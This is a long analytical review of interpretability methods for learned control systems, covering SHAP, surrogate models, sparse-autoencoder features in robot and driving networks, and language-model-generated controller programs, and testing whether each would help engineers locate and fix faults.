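Some philosophers think the search for interpretability is a mistake. They object that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few rules, makes an algorithm interpretable. They add that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that people who treat it as the goal may overlook other ways to get what they wanted.

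In response to the charge that "interpretable" is vague, Lipton says that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which definition they mean and show that the model meets it. The four conditions provide a definition for tracing faults. Researchers can test whether a controller meets them by counting how often engineers fail to locate a fault or make a wrong prediction.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept that problems with opaque systems may have other solutions, but see no reason to give up on defining interpretability. They blame much of the confusion on people who use "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. On their account, a neural network is already explainable, because its weights and inputs together account for its output. Adding more weights makes the explanation harder to understand, but the network is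 still explainable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

This definition fits the example of the network that had learned to correct for an inaccurate radar. The full list of multiplications explains why the car braked late after the workshop fitted an accurate radar. "The network treats 39 metres as 41" is an interpretation of that explanation and is much more useful to an engineer. But an explanation can become easier to understand without showing anyone how to change the network, so the definition does not include Bosio and Mueller's demand.

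Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of its long record and the institutions that test medicines, even though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. People could also understand every step of an algorithm that allocates donor organs and distrust it because they can see that it penalises drivers of red sports cars. They conclude that people can trust a model they cannot understand if it is reliable and its use has a good ethical justification.

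Their argument is somewhat convincing for controllers that have run unchanged for years, and it is consistent with Doshi-Velez and Kim's view of well-tested systems. It is weaker for software that, unlike paracetamol, changes often. In August 2025, for example, a software update caused Waymo cars with a good record to start passing stopped school buses. Babic and colleagues also focus mainly on whether people should accept a system's decisions, whereas engineers investigating an unexplained crash already know that something was unacceptable and have to decide what to change.

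Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. Such understanding is useful for predicting side effects, but the separate braking rule shows that engineers can achieve some safety without it. So interpretability isn't required for every safe system, though engineers still need to locate faults and predict the effects of corrections, whatever those abilities are called.

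### Do people do better with readable models?

Experiments can test whether readable models help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest study considered here, reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The task has little to do with control, but the study tests three abilities that an operator would need. Some participants had a formula with two inputs and others had one with eight. In each group, some saw the numbers inside the formula while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

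People who saw the multipliers in the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output, while those who saw the multipliers in the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no numbers. The eight-input formula is still much smaller than the decision trees and programs that researchers often describe as interpretable.

Seeing the small formula did not make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by following it. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see this number corrected the price less than people who could not.

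The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This suggests a display for plant operators should draw attention to unusual inputs before it shows how the controller works. The result is weaker evidence about accident investigators, who already know that something went wrong and have time to study the details. The participants were also members of the public, and nobody asked them to find or correct a defect in the formula.

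In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit a learned controller. Fifty participants played a cooking game in which they prepared and delivered soup with a computer-controlled partner. Each played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In four of the five groups, a small decision tree trained by reinforcement learning controlled the partner. One group could edit the tree between rounds, another saw it after the computer had retrained it, a third could look at it but not change it, and a fourth never saw it. In the fifth group, a neural network controlled the partner.

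Players who could see the tree gained no measurable benefit over those who played with the same tree unseen. In one kitchen, players who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it. In the other, where players had to pass items across a barrier, editing brought no significant gain. The average score there fell after the first round and rose again later. Paleja and colleagues compare this pattern with the early friction in human teams, but people may simply have misjudged what their first edits would do.

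The neural network beat all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it beat the three groups that could not edit the tree, but its advantage over the group that could was not statistically significant. The comparison was uneven because the trees had learned to play less well. In simulated games before the study, the network scored 403 to the tree's 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. The experiment could also have missed moderate differences because each group had only ten people.

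In the kitchen where editing helped, participants familiar with decision trees improved more than others. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which beginners performed better when given short explanations based on their partner's status, but not when shown its complete decision tree. That partner followed a hand-written policy, so the result may not carry over to learned ones, but it is consistent with the idea that an operator in the middle of a task needs something much shorter than the controller's full logic.

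None of these experiments tested everything Bosio and Mueller demand. The apartment study measured prediction but not modification, and the cooking study, which did measure modification, did not ask people to predict its effects. Bosio and Mueller edited one of their own programs by hand and improved its results in simulation, but they are experts working on their own system, and they acknowledge that user studies could help show how well the approach works for other people.

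A suitable study would plant known faults in a readable controller and a neural network that had performed equally well beforehand. Engineers who had built neither would receive the log of a failure and the same amount of time to correct each controller. The researchers would record whether the engineers found the fault, whether the correction worked and what else it changed. Before each test run, they would also ask the engineers to predict the result, because people can find a working correction by trial and error without understanding its consequences.

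## Do explanations of a trained network reveal the fault?

Planting a known fault would also be a fair test of after-the-fact explanations, which use a separate method to explain a trained network's behaviour without changing the network. In the cut-in crash, the controller should have braked but held the car's speed when the gap was 25.5 metres and the closing speed was 20 m/s. If a neural network had made that decision, investigators could ask which inputs led to it, what simpler rule the network seems to follow, or which internal signals produced the command.

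### Scoring the inputs

The best-known method for scoring inputs is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference situation, switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched.

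The hand-written braking rule is a good test case because its fault is known. Suppose investigators treat it as a black box with two inputs. Their reference input is a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 22 m/s, at which the rule brakes at 8 m/s².

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | 16 × gap | Speed squared | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (reference) | 22 (reference) | 320 | 484 | 8 |
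| 25.5 (actual) | 22 (reference) | 408 | 484 | 8 |
| 20 (reference) | 20 (actual) | 320 | 400 | 8 |
| 25.5 (actual) | 20 (actual) | 408 | 400 | 0 |

If they switch the gap first, nothing changes until they switch the speed, which removes all 8 m/s² of braking. In the other order, the gap removes all of it. Each input therefore scores −4, and the two scores add up to the whole difference from the reference. With n inputs, the score of input j is

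φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

These scores are correct, because both the gap and the closing speed led the car to hold its speed, but they don't reveal the fault. The corrected rule rightly holds the speed when the gap is 27.5 metres and the closing speed is 20 m/s, and with the same reference its scores are also −4 and −4. A mistake and a correct decision therefore get the same explanation. The scores also depend on the reference. If investigators choose ordinary traffic as the reference, with a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the faulty rule holds the speed in all four combinations, and both inputs score zero.

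In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a neural network that controls the compressed air supply of a tool factory. They trained the network in a simulator to set the output of up to three compressors from the air pressure, a short demand forecast and the compressors' current levels. In a simulated run on one day of recorded factory demand, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

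They scored 120 states against 1,024 random reference states. Pressure had the most influence, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure raised the compressors' output and high pressure reduced it, as an engineer would expect. A simpler method, which measures how much the output responds to a slight change in each input, gave mostly the same ranking. In one set-up with three compressors, though, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the first forecast value, while the simpler method ranked it below.

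Bezold and colleagues did not plant a fault in the network, but they did examine a version that they stopped training after only five rounds. For this version, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the pressure. The researchers suggest that such a ranking may be noise, and conclude that explanations are informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. An investigator could instead treat the ranking as evidence of a fault, because a controller that responds more to a compressor's level than to the pressure is probably defective. But anyone could have seen that this controller was bad by running it, so the example is little evidence that SHAP can reveal subtle faults. The scores also apply to the sum of the compressor commands, where the effects of a fault that wrongly shifts work from one compressor to another could cancel out.

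SHAP is more informative when engineers plot an input's scores over a range of situations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) applied it to a learned flight controller in a simulated aircraft. They found that even at steep angles, where the aircraft responds in complicated ways, the controller's commands were nearly proportional to its inputs, although the slope kept changing. Flight engineers know how to judge a slope, so they could compare this one with the one they would have chosen.

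### Replacing the network with a simpler model

Another approach is to study a simpler model built to behave like the network. Some researchers copy a network into a decision tree. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, built a set of logical statements from simulated records of a learned traffic-light controller. An engineer can use this model to find how likely a particular green light is when a given stretch of road is occupied.

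For a controller in a closed loop, it may be more useful to know what the controller seems to be trying to achieve. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, estimate this in two steps. They first approximate the machine's behaviour near the run in question with linear equations. They then search for the weights q and r with which the observed commands would minimise

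total cost = Σ (q × error² + r × command²)

In a car, the error could be the difference between the actual and desired gap, and the command would be the braking. If r came out much larger than q, the controller would be behaving as if hard braking were worse than a short gap. Investigators would then have a reason to examine the reward used in training.

Porcari and colleagues tested the method on conventional predictive controllers, which plan a few steps ahead to minimise a cost function written by the designer, so the correct answer was known. In a simple system with two state variables, the designer's weights on the errors were 0.3 and 0.1. When the controller planned ten steps ahead, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112. With five steps, it gave 0.014 and 0.041, which are much too small and put the larger weight on the wrong error.

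The researchers point out that the weights recovered for five steps reproduce the controller's movements better than the designer's weights do. The recovered weights therefore describe its behaviour well, but they would mislead an engineer looking for the fault. The engineer would see 0.014 where the designer had set 0.3 and suspect the weights, although the designer's weights were right and only the planning distance had changed. Similarly, for a pendulum controller that also planned five steps ahead, the recovered weights were about 12 and 28 near the upright position, while the designed weights were 1,000 and 100. The researchers did not test the method on a neural network or plant a defect.

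Linear approximations can also miss the braking decision. At a gap of 25.5 metres, a change of a few centimetres does not alter the rule's command, so a linear model built there does not include braking, even though the threshold that caused the crash is only half a metre away.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies linear approximation to the inside of a network. For one chosen input, the method calculates how strongly the inputs affect each hidden neuron and how strongly each neuron affects the output, then combines the two into a score of the neuron's importance. Moon demonstrated it on two networks with four and six hidden neurons. Neither network was a controller or had a planted fault.

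In the smaller network, the scores ranged from 0.191 to 0.002. But because this network has only one input, the formula ranks the neurons purely by how strongly the input affects them, so a neuron with no effect on the output could rank first. In the larger network, the strength of the main internal pathway fell from 0.198 to 0.060 when Moon chose a different input, so investigators would need a separate analysis for every moment of a crash.

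### Finding the layer that matters most

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, measured the importance of each layer by its effect on the machine. They simulated a spacecraft that turns by speeding up or slowing down four internal wheels. A conventional controller steers it, and a neural network with six layers adds corrections when wheels weaken. The researchers made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and calculated

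effect of a layer = average tracking error with the layer changed − average tracking error with the original weights

The tracking error is the difference between the spacecraft's actual and intended movement. A negative value means the changes tended to reduce the error. Layer 4 had the lowest value, so the researchers let that layer keep learning during flight. One wheel then lost 50 per cent of its effectiveness and another lost 75 per cent. The spacecraft followed its intended path more closely when layer 4 adapted than when layer 1, layer 5 or no layer did.

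The faults here were in the spacecraft's wheels, and the method found a good place in the network to compensate for them. That is useful for keeping the spacecraft under control but could mislead an investigator looking for the defect. A layer is also a large place to search, since most layers in the cruise-control network have 420 adjustable numbers.

### Reading and changing internal features

Recent work on networks that drive robots and cars looks for smaller and more meaningful parts. Each layer of a large network passes on a long list of numbers, and each number usually mixes pieces of many different quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

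reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. Ideally, each feature then follows one thing, such as a red light. Researchers name a feature after whatever is happening when it is active, and can test the name by forcing the feature on or off and watching what the machine does.

This could help with a car that did not brake, even if a single network ran everything from camera to brakes. Suppose the network had one feature for a vehicle ahead, another for a short gap and another for imminent braking. If the vehicle feature stayed off, the network probably missed the vehicle. If the vehicle feature came on but the gap feature did not, the network probably misjudged the distance. If both came on but the braking feature came on late, the fault was probably in the decision to brake.

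There is some evidence that driving networks contain such features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found groups of features related to speed, braking and the intended route in a simple planning network with one camera. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or stop sign in the picture. Increasing or decreasing a single feature changed the braking and the path in a predictable direction. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) links features to the separate scores, such as safety, that a driving network gives each possible path. If a feature turns out to be an accident of the training data, an engineer can set it to zero without retraining the network.

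Such a repair is safe only if the feature does only one thing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested this in robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, by setting features linked to particular events to zero. Doing this in the part of one network that generates movements made the success rate collapse, by nearly the same amount whether or not a test involved those events. Other features seem to have backups. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied several robot networks and found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried.

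*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests MIND, the most direct attempt to diagnose failures from features, on three robot networks. In one, OpenVLA, each dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 are active at a time. A feature gets a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", only if the name is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, including in new attempts. When a robot's hand closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision if the closing feature is active while the "gripper near bowl" feature is still off.

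Many of the names given to features passed a causal test. For 12 of 14 movements in OpenVLA, forcing one feature on made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps, compared with at most 25 per cent without it. But in another network, π0.5, forcing on a feature that reliably predicted movement in one direction, and was named for it, reduced that movement from 36 to 6 per cent of steps.

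MIND detected failures very well. On π0.5 in simulation, it gave a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher alarm score than a successful one 99.1 per cent of the time. It was much worse at identifying the type of failure. On OpenVLA, it classified 15 of 48 failures correctly, about as many as a simple rule that used the same features. On a real robot with a pot and a lid, it classified 3 of 8 correctly. The simulator's labels describe only visible outcomes, so even a correct classification does not confirm the internal cause. The researchers moved and rotated objects to make π0.5 fail more often, but they did not plant a defect in any network.

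Grant and colleagues came closer to explaining why a network fails. One robot could put a tin of soup into a basket, but when they moved the basket five centimetres, the robot put the soup on the floor. To find out why, they recorded the network's internal signals during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. In simulation, the network π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 attempts. They repeated the test with a real arm, moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing its hand where there was no object.

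The researchers conclude that the network ties its movements to fixed coordinates, which would explain why moving an object a few centimetres can make it fail. An engineer could add training examples with objects in more positions. However, the researchers inserted the signals near the end of the part that generates movements, where the signals may already be close to the finished commands. Without the insertion, the same real arm reached for the moved object. The experiment shows that these late signals carry coordinates, but it is weaker evidence that fixed coordinates caused the original failures. In two of the other networks, the recorded task prevailed only 52.1 and 57.0 per cent of the time.

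### Does the explanation match the network?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations with descriptions of what a person would have done with the same input. For example, "the gap looked long enough" may sound natural as an explanation for a crash but have nothing to do with what the network computed.

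Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by removing inputs. If the highest-scoring inputs mattered, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it little. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same test for learned controllers, with the fall in performance as the measure.

Removing an input can also put a network in a situation that its training did not cover, such as driving with no distance reading. The car may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the crash. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that the scores predict the effects of changes to within a stated tolerance, and that the changes be of a kind that occurred in training. The paper concerns language models, but both conditions would suit a controller, because an investigator can vary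 the distance reading within the range of normal driving and compare the results with the scores.

Even explanations that pass a test can disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the highest-scoring point on the map changed the decision in about 47 to 52 per cent of steps. Three scoring methods had results within 0.02 of one another on this test, yet they highlighted different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how two published criteria for faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In a lawsuit, each side could present an explanation that is faithful by the criterion it prefers.

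*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features with the effects of altering those features. The network was not a controller. The correlation between the scores and the real effects was 0.256 for the size of the effect and −0.054 for its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. SHAP therefore gave some idea of which features mattered but none of which way they pushed the output. This result and the reversed feature in π0.5 mean that an engineer should check that a "braking" feature makes the car brake before strengthening it.

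### Can an imperfect explanation still help?

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and reply that an explanation only has to lead an engineer to the right test. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues argue that understanding a controller's logic helps people find and correct its errors. The 2025 survey also describes researchers who use explanations to find the critical steps in a run, retrain the controller from those steps and check whether it improves.

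If SHAP indicates that only the gap and the closing speed mattered to the cruise-control network, a table of its commands with 18 intervals per input shrinks from about 1.9 million cells to 324. An engineer could then fix the closing speed at 20 m/s, vary the gap and find that the car starts braking at 25 metres instead of 27. Bezold and colleagues ran similar sweeps, varying the forecast demand at five fixed pressures, and could see where their controller switched on another compressor.

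This is a good reply when the test is easy to run and the engineer knows what the right answer should be. The sweep reveals a fault only because the stopping-distance formula gives 27 metres for comparison. Since the evidence comes from the sweep, it holds even if the SHAP scores were partly wrong. But an explanation that leaves out an important input can lead the engineer to run the wrong test. If SHAP wrongly gives the car's own speed no weight, the engineer will keep that speed fixed during the sweep and may miss a fault that appears only at motorway speeds.

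By the same standard, MIND is more useful for finding when a failure happened than for identifying its type. In simulation, it caught 99 per cent of π0.5's failures, typically 10 steps after they began, which would take an investigator to roughly the right part of the recording. But an engineer who relied on its diagnosis of OpenVLA's failures would start with the wrong type of failure about two times in three.

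Some researchers have begun to test explanations by using them for debugging. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people looked for faults in learned controllers, either by asking questions about the controllers' behaviour or by watching a fixed set of video clips. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) measures an explanation by whether it leads to a successful repair. Such studies also need a comparison group of engineers who have only the log and a simulator, because these engineers can vary the inputs too and may find the 25-metre threshold just as quickly.

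## Can controllers be learned in a form that people can read?

Engineers can train a controller that people can read, such as a short program, a formula or a small decision tree, instead of a neural network that then has to be explained. The person reads the controller itself, so nobody has to ask whether an explanation matches it. It is less certain how well such controllers perform, and how much a person can learn by reading one that a computer wrote.

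### From fuzzy rules to searched programs

Bosio and Mueller name fuzzy controllers and decision trees as earlier attempts at readable controllers. A fuzzy rule for cruise control might read "if the gap is short and the closing speed is high, brake hard". A gap of 40 metres can count as partly short, and the controller blends the commands of all its rules according to how well each one fits. A decision tree uses sharp thresholds instead. VIPER, a method from 2018, copies a trained neural network's behaviour into a decision tree, which is easier to check with mathematical proofs. The copy can lose information, and Hu, Tong and colleagues add in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) that such copies tend not to work beyond the situations the original network could handle.

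Other researchers searched for formulas, as Quade and colleagues did for their oscillators, or for whole programs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) lists several program searches, including one from 2018 guided by a trained neural network. Researchers usually had to design a small programming language for the task first, because a random string of ordinary code almost never runs. Even then, the best methods needed tens of millions of interactions between programs and simulator, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to speed up the search in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*. A language model can also write ordinary Python, so researchers don't have to design a special language.

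### Bosio and Mueller's search

To start a search, Bosio and Mueller write a file with a description of the task, a scoring function and a starter controller that gives random commands. The search then repeats three steps:

1. It puts two of the best programs so far into a prompt, labelled as successive versions, and asks a language model for a better one.
2. It runs each new program in a simulator and adds up the reward.
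3. It discards programs that do not run or that score badly, and stores the rest for later prompts.

The search keeps ten separate populations of programs so it is less likely to get stuck on one early success. From time to time it empties the weaker populations and refills them with the best programs from the others. The language model never changes. Bosio and Mueller used StarCoder2-Instruct, an open model with 15 billion parameters that fits on a single graphics card. Each run generated about 10,000 programs, and finding one that could do the task took around 10 hours.

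The first task was the pendulum whose reward so often produced endless spinning. Its motor can supply only a sixth of the torque needed to lift it from a horizontal position, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The best program amounts to this rule:

command = 5a − 0.9w, if a is between −0.5 and 0.5

command = +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as w, otherwise

Here a is the angle from upright in radians, w is the speed of rotation, and any command above 1 or below −1 runs the motor at full power. Away from the top, the motor pushes as hard as it can in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which makes it swing higher. Within 0.5 radians of upright, about 29 degrees, the first line applies. Its first term pushes the pendulum back towards upright, and its second term slows it down.

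This works only because the program measures a and w in opposite directions. If the pendulum leans and falls to the right, w is positive but a is negative, so both terms push to the left. Bosio and Mueller drop this minus sign when they rewrite the program as a formula. The formula as printed, combined with their equation for the pendulum's motion, would push a leaning pendulum over.

The program still shows what a readable controller offers. An engineer can see where the catching zone begins, which number sets the strength of the push, and that a separate rule handles the swing. Bosio and Mueller suggest that a user could adjust these numbers or smooth the abrupt full-power commands, then return the edited program to the search.

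### The ball and the cup

In the second task, a ball hangs from a cup on a 30-centimetre string, and the controller has to swing the ball up and catch it. The controller receives the horizontal and vertical positions and speeds of the cup and the ball, eight numbers in all, and outputs a target position for the cup.

The best program has ten if-tests that set the horizontal and vertical targets to 1 or −1, with 0 as the default. Three tests never succeed because they check for positions beyond 0.8, and the cup cannot move more than 0.25 from the centre, while the string lets the ball go only 0.3 further. The remaining tests keep the cup near the right-hand edge and move it mostly up and down. They raise the cup when the ball is low, falling fast or moving fast to the right. Otherwise they lower it if the cup is already moving down or to the right at more than 0.2. Each rule is easy to follow,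 but it is hard to see from the rules why the ball should end up in the cup.

Bosio and Mueller's tidied version of the program contains another sign error. It raises the cup when the ball's height is below 0.2, but the original program they print raises it below −0.2. The ball swings through the heights in between, where the two versions can give opposite commands. The tests used the original programs, so neither slip affects the results, but both show that even specialists can easily misstate a program of about 25 lines.

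Bosio and Mueller watched the simulation and noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines at the end of the program to subtract 0.1 from the cup's target height whenever the ball is more than 0.1 above the cup. They then ran the old and new programs for 10,000 episodes each, with the same random seed. An episode ended when the cup caught the ball or after 15 seconds.

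In the paper's histograms of catching times, the bar for episodes without a catch is much shorter after the edit. Bosio and Mueller do not report the catch rate before or after the edit, or how many starting positions went from a catch to a miss. They also did not ask anyone else to edit the program.

This is the paper's main evidence that people can modify such a controller with a clear understanding of the consequences, but the code's readability helped only a little. Bosio and Mueller found the problem by watching the machine and did not trace it to a faulty line. Their correction uses only the measured positions and the finished command, so an engineer could add the same two lines to the output of a neural network. Readability would have mattered more if they had needed to change one of the existing tests.

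### Tuning the numbers separately

A language model can propose a sensible structure for a program but choose poor numbers. The search may then discard a good structure because one wrong threshold gave the program a low score. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles structure and numbers separately. It replaces every number in a new program with a placeholder. An optimiser then makes 100 rounds of random changes to the numbers and keeps the changes that raise the score.

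The table shows the scores for simulated machines. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and a step is worth at most 1 point.

| Task | Language model alone | With separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot | 33.8 | 152.5 |

The pendulum task gives a point for each step the pendulum spends near upright, and the cup task gives a point for each step with the ball inside. The walking tasks give a tenth of a point per step for every metre per second, up to 10 m/s. The A1's score therefore corresponds to walking backwards at about 1.5 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s. Separate tuning helped most with the machines with the most joints, which is encouraging for larger problems. Bosio and colleagues changed the rewards from the first paper, so their scores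 are not comparable with the earlier ones. They also report no neural network scores on the same tasks.

Every program has fewer than 35 lines, but tuning can make a program harder to understand. In the new ball-in-cup program, one line moves the cup sideways only if a distance is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true. The language model may have proposed a sensible threshold that the optimiser then changed to a value that has no effect. A second condition in the program has the same defect.

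The variable names are a worse problem. The language model labeled the first three inputs as the ball's position and the other five as the cup's position. This cannot be right, because each object moves in a plane and has only two position coordinates. If the inputs come in the same order as in the first paper, the line that appears to compare the horizontal positions of the ball and the cup compares the cup's horizontal position with the ball's height. A reader who trusts the names will find the program easy to follow but misunderstand what it does.

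The search selects programs by their score, so a program with a misleading name or comment can still be selected. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students in computer science to review their programs, and the students said they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. This is weak evidence, because the researchers report no test of whether the students understood the programs correctly.

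### How much performance does readability cost?

Hu and colleagues compared programs found by search with neural networks on two standard tasks. In Lunar Lander, the controller must land a simulated spacecraft on a pad using eight measurements. In Car Racing, it steers a car around a track using small colour images. The search used GPT-4o-mini, a language model that also accepts images. It gave the model the scores of earlier programs and pictures of how they had behaved, so the model could look for the mistake. A similar search without the pictures averaged 79.3 out of 100 on new racetracks, compared with 96.4 with them.

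A second group (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied only the lander in *Code Evolution for Control*. They gave the language model statistics and descriptions of failures instead of pictures. Their best program has 59 lines, while the neural network they compared it with has about 10,000 parameters. Both groups trained their networks with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Study and measure | Program | Neural network |
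|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: Lunar Lander, new landings | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Hu and colleagues: Car Racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Guo and colleagues: Lunar Lander, successful landings | 70% | 60% |
| Guo and colleagues: Lunar Lander, average reward | 144 | 214 |

Hu and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and gave the networks as many simulated episodes as the search. Their results suggest that the two kinds of controller perform about equally well on these tasks. A lander score above 1 would mean a successful landing every time, so neither kind was reliable on new landings. On the five landings used in the search, the programs had averaged 1.09 and the networks 1.03, so the programs' performance dropped more on new landings.

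The success rates that Guo and colleagues report are less persuasive. They scored each program on ten landings, and if the success rates are also based on ten landings each, 70 and 60 per cent differ by a single landing. The 70 per cent figure also comes from the best program found in a longer search. Five shorter searches with the same method averaged 40 per cent.

The averages also show how badly the program fails. A landing counts as a success if it earns at least 200 points, so successes in 70 per cent of attempts contribute at least 140 points to the average of 144. The failures must therefore average about 12 points or less. For the network's failures to be as bad, its successes would have to average nearly 350 points. Guo and colleagues say the program either succeeds decisively or fails completely, and think its sharp thresholds may be the reason. Above a height of 0.6, for example,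 the program brakes only when the descent is faster than 1.0. They still recommend such programs where only completion of the task matters, but in a safety-critical machine the difference between a rough landing and a crash matters a great deal.

These comparisons suggest that readable controllers perform slightly worse than networks on simple machines with a few meaningful inputs. The gap can be larger for other readable forms, such as the decision trees in the cooking game. Both lander studies compared their programs with networks that had a limited training budget, and Guo and colleagues used the default settings. Neither study shows how programs would compare with a network that specialists had spent months improving.

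### A steel mill that stopped making progress

Siboni and colleagues used simulated hot steel rolling to study how to choose and check the programs that a search produces. A mill squeezes a hot slab repeatedly between rollers until it reaches the required thickness. Before each pass, the controller decides how much to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers did not compare the programs with neural networks, arguing that the budgets differ and that their formal checks do not apply to networks.

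In 52 searches, a language model (nearly always Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote programs and received a breakdown of each program's score. Half the searches found their best program by the fourth attempt, and searches of 10 to 20 attempts made the best use of a fixed budget. The best program overall scored 55.5, and a simple hand-written controller scored 41.0. The program controlled the steel's temperature much better, but in 81 further tests it exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, while the hand-written controller exceeded them 4 times.

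The researchers then checked 174 programs with an automatic proof tool. It proved that none of them would ever roll the steel too thin, exceed the permitted reduction in a pass or order a negative reduction. But when the researchers tried 42 new jobs outside the range used in the search, the best program failed to finish five, compared with two for the hand-written controller.

The failure on one of these jobs is easy to follow. The mill had to reduce a slab from 100 to 2 millimetres, and had reached 5.400015 millimetres. That left 3.400015 millimetres to remove, 0.000015 more than the mill allowed in one pass, so the program's rule for finishing in a single pass did not apply. Another rule ordered a reduction of 0.5 millimetres instead. The simulator treats anything under 1 millimetre as no reduction, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the program repeated the command until the job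 ran out of passes.

Because the program was readable, the researchers could put the recorded numbers into it and find the comparison that went wrong, as the engineers did with the faulty braking rule. They could also state a missing requirement, that the program must order a pass of at least 1 millimetre whenever at least 1 millimetre remains and the mill allows it. If the controller had been a neural network, they could have seen that it kept repeating an ineffective command, but they would have had no comparison to correct.

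But the readable code did not prevent the failure. The search, the proofs and the automatic tests had all failed to reveal it, and a rounding difference this small is easy to overlook when reading the code. The same program contains a "conservative" rule that can never run, because an earlier rule always handles its cases first. An engineer who reads only that rule could believe the program has a cautious mode.

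Siboni and colleagues recommend keeping three to five programs that do well on different jobs, simulating each new job with all of them and using the best result. Groups of four programs completed 41 or 42 of the 42 new jobs. This is a sensible way to run a mill if the simulator is accurate, but an investigator then has to read several programs and find out why the system chose the one that failed.

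### Camera images

Nearly all these programs take measured quantities as input, such as a height, a speed or a temperature. The exception is Car Racing, which supplies images of 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 27,648 numbers per image. Hu and colleagues' programs still drove slightly better than the networks, so readable code can work from images, at least when the images are simple.

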